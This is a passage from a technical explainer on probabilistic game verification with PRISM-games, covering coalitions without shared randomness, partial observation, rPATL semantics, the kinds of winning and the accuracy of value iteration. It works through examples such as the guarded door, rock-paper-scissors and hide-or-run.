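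The same reasoning can be used to check the fast method. In the largest radio game, with four channels and six packets per sensor, taking turns succeeds with probability (3/4)¹² ≈ 0.032, which is also the value with shared randomness. The fast method reported 0.024, about a quarter too low. Brice and colleagues describe its results as very close to the exact ones, which holds for the small pursuit games but not here. Some of the smaller gaps between private and shared values in their results may therefore come from the solver.

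They also used a solver for logical formulas to test almost-sure winning on seven pursuit games. On the largest, which had 1,728 states, the solver took 94 seconds with private randomness, while PRISM-games took 42 seconds with shared randomness. In all seven games, the yes-or-no answer was the same for private and shared randomness.

Memory becomes useful again if the opponent is limited to the same probabilities in every round. In another of their examples, two teammates have one chance to both name the same letter, *a* or *b*, as the opponent, and one of them can first call for practice rounds that reveal what the opponent played. Memoryless teammates can ensure only a 1/4 chance of success. Teammates who remember the opponent's last letter can ensure 1/2 by both copying it. The remembered letter coordinates them much as a shared coin would, and the opponent cannot exploit this because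 it cannot change strategy.

To distinguish the two cases, Brice and colleagues propose Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL), a logic that marks every statement about what a coalition can ensure as either "sh", for shared randomness, or "ind", for individual randomness. In the sliding door example, the robots can win almost surely under "sh" but not under "ind", and they can win with probability above 0.3 under both. PRISM-games does not support statements marked "ind".

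### The guarded door

In the sliding door game, independent robots cannot raise their chance of winning above a fixed limit. In other games they can get as close to certainty as they like without reaching it, which is known as limit-sure winning. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up paper, illustrates this with a guarded door. In each round, each of two robots either tries to cross or hides, while a guard scans one of them. If both try to cross, they get stuck in the doorway and fail for good. If only one tries, it gets through unless the guard is scanning it. If the guard is scanning it, or if both robots hide, they play another round.

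The robots use a shared coin to pick which one crosses in each round. They get through with probability 1/2 per round, so they eventually get through with probability 1.

Without one, let each robot try to cross with a small probability ε. Whichever robot the guard scans, the other crosses alone with probability ε(1−ε). Both try with probability ε². The probability of eventually succeeding is therefore

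ε(1−ε) / (ε(1−ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

The robots can make this probability as close to 1 as they like, but never exactly 1. To rule out failure, they would have to make sure at most one of them had a chance of crossing in any round, and the guard would then scan that one every time.

A small ε makes the game slow, because each round settles it only with probability ε. A 99% chance of success takes 100 rounds on average, compared with two for robots with a shared coin. Under a deadline, if *v* is the best success probability the robots can ensure with one round fewer, their best choice is ε = (1−*v*)/2, which gives a success probability of ((1+*v*)/2)². Starting from *v* = 0, this comes to 0.25 with one round, 0.39 with two and about 0.74 with ten, compared with 0.999 for ten rounds with a shared coin.

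The first paper had left open how hard it is to decide whether a team can win limit-surely. Brice and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete as well. Their proof uses the fact that only the relative sizes of very small probabilities matter. At the guarded door, the probability of failure is of order ε² and that of success is of order ε, so success becomes overwhelmingly more likely than failure as ε shrinks. For the opposite goal of staying within a set of safe states forever, they find that limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide and can be decided in polynomial time. They also credit de Alfaro and Faella with showing in 2003 that almost-sure winning without shared randomness is NP-complete.

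Whether a real team has a shared coin depends on how its designers built it. The follow-up gives two examples of agents without one: sensors that have lost their network connection, and components that were programmed together and then shipped to different places. In the second case, the designers could install the same list of random numbers in every component before shipping. That would work as a shared coin as long as the components stayed synchronized and no opponent could read the list.

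### What each player can see

Independent robots hide only their current random draw from each other. The robots and the opponent all observe the same state. This follows from the definition of a strategy, since a history includes every state so far and each state includes the value of every variable.

Suppose one agent hides a bit, 0 or 1, and another then guesses it. A turn-based model has to store the bit in a variable to record whether the guess is right. The guesser's strategy can depend on that variable, so PRISM-games will compute that the guesser can guess correctly with probability 1. The true probability is 1/2, because a guesser who tosses a fair coin is right half the time whatever the bit is, and no guesser can do better if the first agent chooses the bit by tossing a fair coin.

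A concurrent model fixes the problem in this case because the guesser learns nothing between the hiding and the guess. If the two agents choose at the same time, the guesser cannot use the bit, and the value is 1/2. Suppose instead that the guesser first gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. The reading depends on the bit, so the bit must already be in the state when the guesser acts. The true value is now 0.8, but a model with full observation still gives 1. The modeller could make the guesser commit to a complete plan at the start, such as "guess whatever the sensor shows", but with two possible guesses and ten yes-or-no readings there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such plans, one for each way of assigning a guess to the 1,024 possible sequences of readings.

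If the coalition has information in the model that its real members lack, the computed guarantee may be too high. If only the opponents have extra information, the guarantee still holds but may be lower than necessary. In the hidden-bit game, for example, the hider can ensure a wrong guess with probability 0 in the turn-based model, but with probability 1/2 in reality. Coalitions are especially prone to overestimates because the model merges their members into one player that sees everything any member sees. Two robots with separate cameras, for example, are modelled as if each could see the other's images.

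### Partial observation with one agent and with several

PRISM can handle hidden information when there is a single decision-maker. The model type is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the modeller declares what the agent can see. Here is the hidden bit with a coin toss in place of the hider:

```
pomdp

observable "t" = t;
observable "right" = right;

module game
  t     : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = hide, 1 = guess, 2 = over
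  bit   : [0..1] init 0;
  right : bool init false;

  []       t=0 -> 0.5 : (bit'=0) & (t'=1) + 0.5 : (bit'=1) & (t'=1);
  [guess0] t=1 -> (right'=(bit=0)) & (t'=2);
  [guess1] t=1 -> (right'=(bit=1)) & (t'=2);
  []       t=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The agent sees the stage of the game and, at the end, whether the guess was right, but never the bit. The query `Pmax=? [ F right ]` returns 0.5, but it returns 1 if the model type is `mdp` and there are no observable lines.

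An agent in a POMDP has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, given what it has seen. With the 80% sensor, one reading of 1 raises the probability that the bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second, independent reading of 1 raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Beliefs can take a continuous range of values even when the model has only a few states, so PRISM uses a finite grid of beliefs to compute lower and upper bounds on the answer. No algorithm can solve the problem exactly in general when the property has no time bound.

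PRISM's manual gives two further restrictions. The target must be observable, meaning that if one state is a target, every state that looks the same to the agent must be one too. The tool also computes the answer for a single starting state, not for all of them. PRISM supports POMDPs with real-time clocks as well, but the agent must be able to see every clock.

These model types do not cover several agents with different information. A single agent can summarise its past as one belief about the state. When several agents have each seen something different, a good choice for one depends on what the others have seen, what they will do as a result, and what they expect it to do. A single belief about the state does not capture this, even when the agents share a goal and have no opponent.

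The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of moves. An agent that sees one of two signals after each move could be in any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations over four moves. With two actions available in each, it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic plans. Two such agents have about a billion pairs of plans, and a fifth move raises this to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Better search methods help in some cases, but Brice and colleagues note that the general problem for cooperating agents with a fixed time limit is NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems the question is open.

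Hidden information also remains a difficulty in extensions of these games to agents with neural-network perception. The 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes games in which each agent observes its surroundings through an image classifier or similar network. But the solution method it reports for two directly opposed sides assumes that both can observe the full state.

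## Reachability properties and the meanings of a guaranteed win

The PRISM-games logic rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) puts a coalition in front of the P and R operators used for the two-route robot. For example, `<<rbt1>> Pmax=? [ F "goal1" ]` returns the highest probability of reaching the goal, `goal1`, that robot 1 can ensure whatever the other players do. But "ensure" has several meanings, and in some concurrent games no single strategy achieves the probability this query returns.

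### The operators

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the logic for concurrent games with a grammar. Leaving out the formulas about equilibria, it is:

```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P∼q [ψ] | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩R∼x [ρ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
ρ ::= I=k | C≤k | F φ
```

A formula φ is true or false in each state. The symbol *a* is a label such as "goal", ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ names a coalition, and ∼ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. A path formula ψ describes a path. X φ means φ holds in the next state, U is "until", as before, and F φ stands for true U φ. A reward formula ρ specifies the reward to average, which can be the reward of the state reached after *k* steps (I=k), the total over *k* steps (C≤k), or the total until φ first holds (F φ). The R operator also names the reward structure it uses.

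A state satisfies ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q [ψ] if

*C* has a strategy such that, for every strategy of the other players, the probability of ψ is at least *q*.

The R operator works the same way but uses an expected reward instead of a probability. In both cases, the members of *C* act as one player and can base their joint choices on shared random outcomes that the other players cannot see.

The plain P operator requires the bound to hold for every strategy, which is why `P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ]` was false of the two-route robot. Adding `<<robot>>` requires only that the robot have some strategy that meets the bound. If the same model is written as a one-player game, `<<robot>> P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ]` is therefore true, because always taking the long route meets the bound.

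When the property sets an upper bound, the coalition tries to keep the probability low rather than high. Parker (2012), in *Automated Game-theoretic Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, gives the example ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩P<0.01 [F≤10 error], which is true if players 1 and 3 can keep the probability of an error within ten steps below 1%.

The numerical forms ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=? [ψ] and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmin=? [ψ] return the value of the game in which the coalition C tries to maximise or minimise the probability of ψ and all the other players try to do the opposite. Since these games are determined, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=? [ψ] equals Pmin=? [ψ] for the coalition of all the other players.

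### Two robots on a grid

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the operators with two robots that move at the same time on a square grid, each towards its own goal. In the tool's notation, their first formula is

```
<<rbt1>> Pmax=? [ !"crash" U<=10 "goal1" ]
```

This is the highest probability with which robot 1 can ensure that it arrives within ten steps and without a crash on the way. The formula places no condition on what happens after robot 1 arrives, so a crash in the next step does not count against it. The answer also assumes that robot 2 does whatever harms robot 1 most, even if that means never reaching its own goal. (The equilibrium formulas cover robots that each pursue their own goal.)

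The second formula is about rewards. If the reward structure `crashes` gives 1 to every state where the robots have crashed, then

```
<<rbt2>> R{"crashes"}<=1.5 [ F "goal2" ]
```

is true if robot 2 can keep the expected number of crashes before it reaches its goal to 1.5 or less. Here too the expected reward is infinite if robot 2 might never arrive, so the formula also requires a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1. It does not limit the crashes in any one run. A robot that never crashes in 99 runs out of 100 and crashes 150 times in the other one still averages 1.5.

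### All together, all against, or one coalition against the rest

We can ask three easily confused questions about the same goal. An example goal in rock-paper-scissors is that player 1 wins a round before player 2 does, written `win!=2 U win=1` in the model.

| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can all the players achieve together? | ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩Pmax=? | 1 |
| What happens if all the players act against the goal? | ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩Pmin=? | 0 |
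| What can player 1 ensure against player 2? | ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Pmax=? | 1/2 |

If the players cooperate to make player 1 win, player 1 can play rock while player 2 plays scissors. If both want player 1 to fail, they can swap moves. The third answer always lies between the other two.

PRISM also computes the first two answers when a modeller puts every agent's choices into one MDP. Pmax is then the probability of reaching the goal if all the agents do their best to help, so it is not a guarantee for any one of them. Pmin is guaranteed however the agents behave, but it is often too pessimistic because it is calculated as if even the agents who want the goal work against it.

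*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Šimaitis, 2013) describes the original version of rPATL for turn-based games and gives an example in which the answer depends on the coalition. Three agents form teams to complete tasks, and one task needs two resources. Agent 1 has one resource and can start a team, and agent 2 has the other and can join. Agent 3 can then either stay idle or start work on a second task, which lets both tasks finish. If it stays idle, the first task is completed with probability 1/2, and the protocol restarts with probability 1/2.

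Agent 1 alone cannot ensure any positive probability of completing the first task, because agent 2 can refuse to join. Agents 1 and 2 together can ensure completion within five steps with probability 0.5, and all three can ensure it with probability 1. Without the deadline, agents 1 and 2 can also ensure completion with probability 1, because agent 3 cannot keep causing restarts forever.

The same example shows why the original logic has more than one kind of reward formula. Suppose starting a team costs 50. Agents 1 and 2 need two attempts on average if agent 3 stays idle, so the expected cost is 100. Agent 1 can also start a team for 5, but this fails permanently with probability 0.2. Under the usual rule, never finishing counts as an infinite cost, so any use of the cheaper start makes the expected cost infinite. A second rule, written Fᶜ, counts only what the agents spend. The expected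 cost *c* then satisfies *c* = 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × *c*, so *c* = 25/3, or about 8.3. This is much lower than 100, but the agents now complete the task with probability only 2/3.

A third rule, F⁰, counts the accumulated reward only if the target is reached, like a bonus paid on completion. It can make an optimal strategy depend on what the player has earned so far. In an example of Parker's, a player can either stop and keep the total or gamble, which adds 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses everything. A player with nothing should gamble, because one gamble raises the expected total to 0.5, but a player who already has 2 should stop, because one more gamble would reduce the expected total to 1.5.

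### Formulas inside formulas

Since a coalition formula is true or false in each state, it can serve as the target of another one. PRISM-games works from the inside out, first finding the states where the inner formula holds and then treating them as if they had a label. Parker's example has a sensor and a repairer:

⟨⟨sensor⟩⟩P<0.01 [F ¬⟨⟨repairer⟩⟩P≥0.95 [F operational]]

The negated inner formula holds in states where the repairer cannot ensure a return to operation with probability at least 0.95. The whole formula is true if the sensor can keep the probability of ever entering such a state below 1%.

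The negation is easy to get wrong. One of the two-robot formulas is

⟨⟨rbt1⟩⟩Pmax=? [F ⟨⟨rbt2⟩⟩R≥10 [F goal2]],

where the reward counts steps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe it as the highest probability with which robot 1 can get to a state where robot 2's expected time to its goal is at least ten steps. That sounds like robot 1 getting in robot 2's way. By their definition, however, the inner formula holds wherever robot 2 *has a strategy* that makes its own journey take at least ten steps on average. If robot 2 is free to wander, it can usually do this by wasting time, and the answer may be 1 before anyone has moved. For the obstruction reading, the inner part should be ¬⟨⟨rbt2⟩⟩R<10 [F goal2], meaning that robot 2 cannot ensure an average below ten.

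Each coalition operator also has its own strategy, and these need not fit together. Suppose a delivery robot is at a charger and can leave at any time. The formula

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥1 [G (charging ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥1 [F delivered])]

is true. The robot satisfies the outer part by staying at the charger for ever, and the inner part holds because it *could* leave and deliver. No single strategy does both. Parker notes that requiring one strategy for both levels would make the problem undecidable in general.

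### Four kinds of winning

The statement that a coalition "can reach the goal" can have any of four meanings. The first three come from *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007), and the fourth is the ordinary rPATL threshold.

| Kind of winning | What the coalition has |
|---|---|
| Sure | one strategy under which every possible play reaches the target |
| Almost-sure | one strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 |
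| Limit-sure | for every ε above zero, a strategy that reaches it with probability at least 1 − ε |
| Threshold *q* | one strategy that reaches it with probability at least *q* |

Sure winning implies almost-sure winning, which implies limit-sure winning. An rPATL formula compares a probability with a number, so it cannot distinguish sure winning from almost-sure winning.

The two-route robot wins almost surely by always taking the long route. It does not win surely, because an endless run of failures is possible even though it has probability 0. In turn-based games, almost-sure and limit-sure winning are the same. If a turn-based game also has no random transitions, sure winning is the same as both. All three can differ in concurrent games.

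De Alfaro and colleagues point out that the first three kinds of winning depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If the long route worked only one time in twenty instead of one time in two, the robot would still reach the goal with probability 1, although it would need 20 attempts on average instead of 2. A badly estimated probability therefore does not invalidate such a result, but a transition missing from the model can. If the long route also broke the robot once in a thousand attempts, always taking it would succeed with probability 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998.

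### Winning at rock-paper-scissors

If player 1 plays each move with probability 1/3, it wins each round with probability 1/3 whatever player 2 does. The probability of winning none of the first *k* rounds is (2/3)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero, so player 1 almost surely wins some round. It cannot surely win one, because player 2 might draw or win every round.

Player 2 can also hold player 1 to 1/3 per round by randomising equally. The highest probability of winning at least one of *k* rounds that player 1 can ensure is therefore exactly

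1 − (2/3)ᵏ.

This is about 0.56 for two rounds, 0.87 for five and 0.983 for ten.

Winning *before the opponent* is harder. With equal randomisation, each round is a win, a loss or a draw with probability 1/3 each, and a draw puts the players back where they started. The probability *x* of winning first satisfies *x* = 1/3 + *x*/3, so *x* = 1/2. Player 2 can ensure the same for itself, so neither player can ensure more. Here are the three queries:

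```
<<player1>> Pmax=? [ F win=1 ]          // 1
<<player1>> Pmax=? [ F<=10 win=1 ]      // about 0.983
<<player1>> Pmax=? [ win!=2 U win=1 ]   // 0.5
```

A report that player 1 "wins with probability 1" would be correct for the first query, even though player 1 is no better at the game than player 2.

### Hide or run

Player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home. Player 2 has a single snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs and player 2 waits or throws, without either seeing the other's choice:

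| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hides** | nothing changes, and they play another round | the snowball is gone, and player 1 gets home |
| **Player 1 runs** | player 1 gets home | the snowball hits player 1, who loses |

Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability ε in every round. Player 2 has only one throw, and it hits only if player 1 happens to run in that same round. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, work this out for a player 2 who throws with probability *x* in each round. Player 1's probability *w* of getting home satisfies

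*w* = ε(1−*x*) + (1−ε)*x* + (1−ε)(1−*x*)*w*.

The first term covers running while player 2 waits, the second covers hiding while player 2 throws, and the third covers another round. The solution is

*w* = 1 − ε*x* / (ε + *x*(1−ε)),

which is lowest when *x* = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. Player 2 therefore does best by throwing immediately, and player 1 still gets home with probability at least 1 − ε. This can be as close to 1 as player 1 likes, so player 1 wins limit-surely and the value of the game is 1.

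No strategy wins with probability 1, however. If player 1's strategy is to keep hiding as long as player 2 waits, player 2 can wait forever and player 1 never gets home. Otherwise, player 2 can wait until the first round in which player 1 might run and then throw, which hits player 1 with positive probability. The guarded door had the same gap between approaching probability 1 and reaching it, but that was because the two robots had no shared coin, whereas player 1 has no teammates to coordinate with.

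In this argument, player 2 chooses a different reply to each of player 1's strategies. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) stress in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that having a reply to every strategy does not mean having one strategy that defeats them all. They show that in some turn-based games that combine several goals, neither side has a winning strategy.

In hide-or-run, player 2 has a single strategy that prevents player 1 from winning with probability 1, whatever player 1 does. For example, player 2 can throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so if player 1 never runs, player 2 keeps the snowball forever with probability at least 1/2. If player 1 might run in some round, player 2 might throw in that round too. A constant throwing probability would not work, because player 2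 would be certain to throw eventually and player 1 could hide until then. Player 2 must therefore count the rounds, and de Alfaro and colleagues prove that no strategy with a fixed amount of memory is enough.

### When the value is exactly the threshold

Hide-or-run shows that a formula such as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1 [F home] is ambiguous. It is true if it means that the value is at least 1, but false if it means that some strategy ensures a probability of at least 1.

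Kwiatkowska and colleagues use both readings. They define rPATL to require a single strategy that meets the threshold against every reply. In their section on algorithms, they state that this is equivalent to the value meeting the threshold, and their computation relies on that test.

The two readings can disagree only if the value is exactly *q*, as it is here. If the value is above *q*, some strategy ensures more than *q*, and if it is below *q*, every strategy has a reply that keeps it below *q*.

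None of the paper's three assumptions about the games it covers excludes hide-or-run. The first concerns total rewards that include negative numbers, and the other two apply only to equilibrium formulas. Hide-or-run has finitely many states and actions, and its formula is a plain reachability probability. The stated equivalence is therefore wrong for this game when *q* = 1. The definition makes the formula false, while the test on the value makes it true.

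The same problem arises for player 2. The formula ⟨⟨2⟩⟩P<1 [F home] is true by the definition, because player 2's counting strategy keeps the probability of reaching home below 1 whatever strategy player 1 uses. The formula is false by the test on the value, because player 2 cannot keep that probability below any fixed number less than 1.

Gabriel Santos, a co-author of the paper, comes closer to resolving this in a doctoral thesis on the same methods. Santos notes that optimal strategies may not exist for properties without a step limit, and says the meaning of the logic is therefore relative to a chosen small error ε. But the formal definition that follows omits ε for these formulas, and the thesis repeats the equivalence. The safest reading of a "true" answer from the value test is that, for any error above zero, the coalition has a strategy that comes within that error of *q*.

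This makes little practical difference to the probability, since a guarantee of 0.999999 is usually as good as 1. It matters more to someone who wants to install a strategy in a robot, because no strategy achieves the reported value. Asking for slightly less, such as P≥0.999, avoids the problem. Turn-based games and properties with a step limit don't have this problem, because optimal strategies always exist for them. In concurrent games without a step limit, only the side trying to reach the target can lack an optimal strategy. Kiefer and colleagues show that a player with finitely many actions who is trying to avoid a state always has an optimal strategy that needs no memory.

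### What "eventually" leaves open

The F operator has no deadline, so even a win with probability 1 may take too long to be useful. Suppose a robot has to complete 20 steps in a row, each step succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends it back to the beginning. The model has only 21 states, and the robot finishes with probability 1. But it needs 2,097,150 steps on average, and its chance of finishing within the first thousand is below 0.0005.

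The bound on the time needed to win depends on the kind of winning. De Alfaro and colleagues show that a player who can win surely can do so in at most as many steps as there are states. A player who can win almost surely has a strategy with a finite expected time, although it can be very long, as in the example above. If a player can win only limit-surely, the expected time has no such bound. In hide-or-run, player 1 can get home with probability at least 0.99 by running with probability 0.01 per round. If player 2 keeps waiting, this takes 100 rounds on average. Running with probability 0.0001 per round raises the guarantee to 0.9999 and the average to 10,000 rounds.

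A modeller who cares about time can put a time limit on F or compute the expected number of steps. The best strategy can differ between the two, as it did for the two-route robot.

F also requires the target to hold only once. A robot that enters its goal square and immediately leaves satisfies `F "goal1"`. If the robot has to be able to stay there, a nested formula can express this:

```
<<rbt1>> Pmax=? [ F <<rbt1>> P>=1 [ G "goal1" ] ]
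```

This is the highest probability with which robot 1 can ensure that it reaches a state from which it can stay at its goal forever, whatever robot 2 does.

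## How the values are computed and how accurate they are

PRISM-games computes a value by giving every state an estimate and repeatedly updating all the estimates. If the property has a deadline, the deadline fixes the number of updates, and the last update gives the answer. Without a deadline, the tool needs a stopping rule, and its usual rule can end the updates too early. In hide-or-run, where the value is 1, a tolerance of one in a million gives an answer of about 0.999.

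### Working back from a deadline

For a path description `a U<=k b`, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute a number vₙ(*s*) for each state *s* and each *n* from 0 to *k*. It is the probability that the coalition can ensure from *s* with *n* steps left:

- vₙ(*s*) = 1 if `b` holds in *s*;
- vₙ(*s*) = 0 if `b` does not hold and either `a` does not hold or *n* = 0;
- otherwise, vₙ(*s*) is the highest average of vₙ₋₁ over the next states that the coalition can ensure with its current move.

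This method is called backward induction, and it produced the earlier table for the two-route robot. In a turn-based game, it takes the maximum over the available actions in the coalition's states and the minimum in the opponents' states. For example, if an opponent chose the robot's route, the probabilities with one, two and three steps left would be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8 instead of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

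### A linear program in every state

In a concurrent game, neither a maximum nor a minimum is enough, because both sides move at once and may need to randomise. Each update of a state therefore requires solving a small one-round game. The coalition's actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₗ are the rows of a matrix, the opponents' actions are the columns, and each entry is the average of the previous estimates over the possible next states:

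*z*ᵢⱼ = Σ δ(*s*, (*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ))(*s′*) · vₙ₋₁(*s′*), summed over all *s′*.

If the coalition plays row *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, the best it can ensure is the solution of a linear program:

maximise *v* subject to
*x*₁*z*₁ⱼ + … + *x*ₗ*z*ₗⱼ ≥ *v* for every column *j*,
*x*₁ + … + *x*ₗ = 1, and every *x*ᵢ ≥ 0.

Take one round of rock-paper-scissors, where player 1 wants to win the round. The matrix has a 1 for each winning pair of moves and a 0 elsewhere:

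| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns give the constraints *x*₂ ≥ *v*, *x*₃ ≥ *v* and *x*₁ ≥ *v*. The smallest of three numbers that add up to 1 is at most 1/3, so the largest possible *v* is 1/3, which player 1 reaches by playing each move equally often. A second program, which minimises *v* over player 2's probabilities, also gives 1/3, so neither side can do better. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 in the matrix, the same program gives the value of 0 found earlier.

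*Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) extends the example to several rounds, with player 1 trying to win a round before player 2 does. A draw now leads to another round, so the zeros on the diagonal become the previous estimate *v′*. Adding the three constraints gives 3*v* ≤ 1 + *v′*, and playing each move with probability 1/3 reaches this bound. The update is therefore *v* = (1 + *v′*)/3, which produces 1/3, 4/9, 13/27, 40/81 and so on, approaching 1/2.

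PRISM-games passes these programs to the LPSolve library. Each program has one variable for each joint action of the coalition, so its size grows exponentially with the number of members. Santos found that creating the solver's variables was also slow enough to matter, so the tool creates enough for the largest matrix at the start and reuses them.

### What the graph settles in advance

If there is no deadline, PRISM-games first finds the states whose values it can determine without arithmetic. To maximise the probability of reaching a target, it computes two sets of states, as Santos describes for version 3.0. It assigns 0 to the states from which the opponents can keep play away from the target with certainty, and 1 to those from which the coalition can reach the target with probability 1. Both sets depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

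Hide-or-run has three states: hiding, home and lost. To find the states with value zero, the algorithm starts with every state except home and removes any state where player 2 has no action that is certain to keep play inside the set. It removes the hiding state, because player 1 can get home by running if player 2 waits and by hiding if player 2 throws. This leaves lost as the only state with value zero.

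The search for states with value 1 starts with all three states as candidates. It keeps a state if player 1, using only actions that cannot lead outside the candidates, can make progress towards the target against every action of player 2. It first removes the lost state, because player 1 cannot get home from there. In the hiding state, running could now lead outside the candidates, so player 1 may only hide, which makes no progress if player 2 waits. The search therefore removes the hiding state too, leaving only home.

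The precomputation therefore misses the hiding state in hide-or-run. Player 1 wins from that state limit-surely but not almost surely, and the tool searches only for almost-sure wins. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the second set as the states with value 1, which would include the hiding state, but the algorithm in Santos's thesis finds a smaller set. That algorithm is based on work by de Alfaro and Henzinger that also covers limit-sure winning, so a tool could add a check for it.

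The almost-sure set is the right one to use for expected rewards. Whatever strategy player 1 chooses, player 2 has a reply that leaves some chance that player 1 never gets home, so the expected number of rounds to get there is infinite.

### Value iteration on hide-or-run

For the remaining states, PRISM-games uses value iteration. It applies the same update as backward induction for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no preset number of steps. The estimates never decrease, and they converge to the value. PRISM-games stops when the relative change in every state is below a tolerance, by default 10⁻⁶.

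This works well for rock-paper-scissors. The estimate after *n* steps is (1 − 1/3ⁿ)/2, so each step removes two-thirds of the remaining error. The tool would stop after 14 steps with an error of about 10⁻⁷.

In hide-or-run, the matrix for the hiding state with current estimate *v* is:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hides** | *v* | 1 |
| **Player 1 runs** | 1 | 0 |

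If player 1 runs with probability ε, the result is ε + (1 − ε)*v* against waiting and 1 − ε against throwing. Player 1 does best by making the two equal, which gives ε = (1 − *v*)/(2 − *v*). The update is therefore

*v* → 1/(2 − *v*),

and from 0 the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, after *n* steps, *n*/(*n* + 1).

Step *n* changes the estimate by 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), but the remaining error is 1/(*n* + 1). The change first falls below a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ at *n* = 1,000, when the estimate is 1000/1001, or about 0.999. The error is then about a thousand times the tolerance. A test based on relative changes stops at almost the same step. Reducing the error to 10⁻⁶ would take a tolerance of about 10⁻¹² and a million steps.

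This happens because each update removes a smaller fraction of the error as the estimate approaches the answer. An update turns an error of *e* into *e*/(1 + *e*), which removes a third of the error when *e* is 0.5 but only 0.1% when *e* is 0.001. The steps become small because progress is slow, but the stopping rule is based on the assumption that small steps mean the estimate is nearly right.

The estimate after *n* steps is the probability of reaching the target that player 1 can ensure within *n* rounds, so it never exceeds the true value, apart from rounding. The reported number is therefore a safe guarantee for a coalition that wants to reach the target, but it understates the risk for one that wants to avoid it. For example, the query `<<player2>> Pmin=? [ F "home" ]` would return 0.999, although the true value is 1.

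Formulas with thresholds can also be evaluated incorrectly. Player 1 can ensure a probability of 0.9995 by running with probability 0.0005 in each round, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥0.9995 [F home] is true, but a test that compares 0.999 with 0.9995 makes it false. If such a formula is nested inside another, the outer computation starts from the wrong set of target states.

### Small changes in simpler models

Value iteration can stop too early even in a model without two players. Suppose a component succeeds with probability one in twenty million at each step, fails permanently with the same probability and otherwise stays as it is. It eventually succeeds with probability 1/2. Starting from 0, value iteration gives one in twenty million after the first step, and it stops there if the absolute change only has to be below 10⁻⁶. If the same threshold applies to the relative change, it continues for nearly a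 million steps and stops at about 0.045.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives no error bound, even for MDPs. The output doesn't show whether an estimate has settled or is still slowly rising.

Expected rewards need an extra precaution because value iteration can settle on a wrong answer from the start. Suppose a robot must reach a goal with the smallest expected total reward *x*, and can either wait with reward 0 or move to the goal with reward 1. Then *x* satisfies *x* = min(*x*, 1), and iteration from 0 stays at 0, although the correct value is 1 because the robot never reaches the goal by waiting. PRISM-games therefore runs value iteration twice. The first run replaces every zero reward with a small positive number γ, so waiting adds to the total and the estimate rises to 1. The second run restores the original rewards and starts from the first run's result, so the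 estimate stays at 1. A larger γ can speed up the first run but slow down the second.

### Closing in from both sides

A sound method computes an upper bound alongside the lower one and stops when the two are close enough. For the slow component, the upper bound starts at 1 and falls towards 1/2, while the lower bound rises towards 1/2. The error is at most the gap between the bounds, however small the individual steps are.

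In hide-or-run, the upper bound starts at 1, the correct value, and stays there. The method would be slow, taking a million steps to close the gap between the bounds to 10⁻⁶, but it would not stop early.

In many games the upper bound gets stuck above the true value. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) shows this with a variant in which player 1 may slip. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home, stays put, or falls and loses, each with probability 1/3. The value is now 1/2. The lower bound rises from 0 to 0.25, then 0.36, and converges to 0.5, but the upper bound stays at 1.

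To see why, suppose the current estimate is *v*. Hiding gives *v* against waiting and 1 against throwing, while running gives (1 + *v*)/3 and 0. If *v* is at least 1/2, hiding is at least as good against both moves, so the update returns *v*. Every number from 1/2 to 1 therefore solves the equation. The upper bound includes a future win that never happens if player 1 keeps hiding and player 2 keeps waiting.

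Such a trap is an end component, a set of states in which play can stay forever if both sides choose suitable actions. In MDPs, a tool can merge or remove these sets beforehand without changing the answer. In turn-based games, it can lower the upper bound inside the set to the bound given by the best exit. This is harder in concurrent games because there may be no best exit. Player 1 must run with some positive probability to leave the hiding place, but a smaller positive probability always does better.

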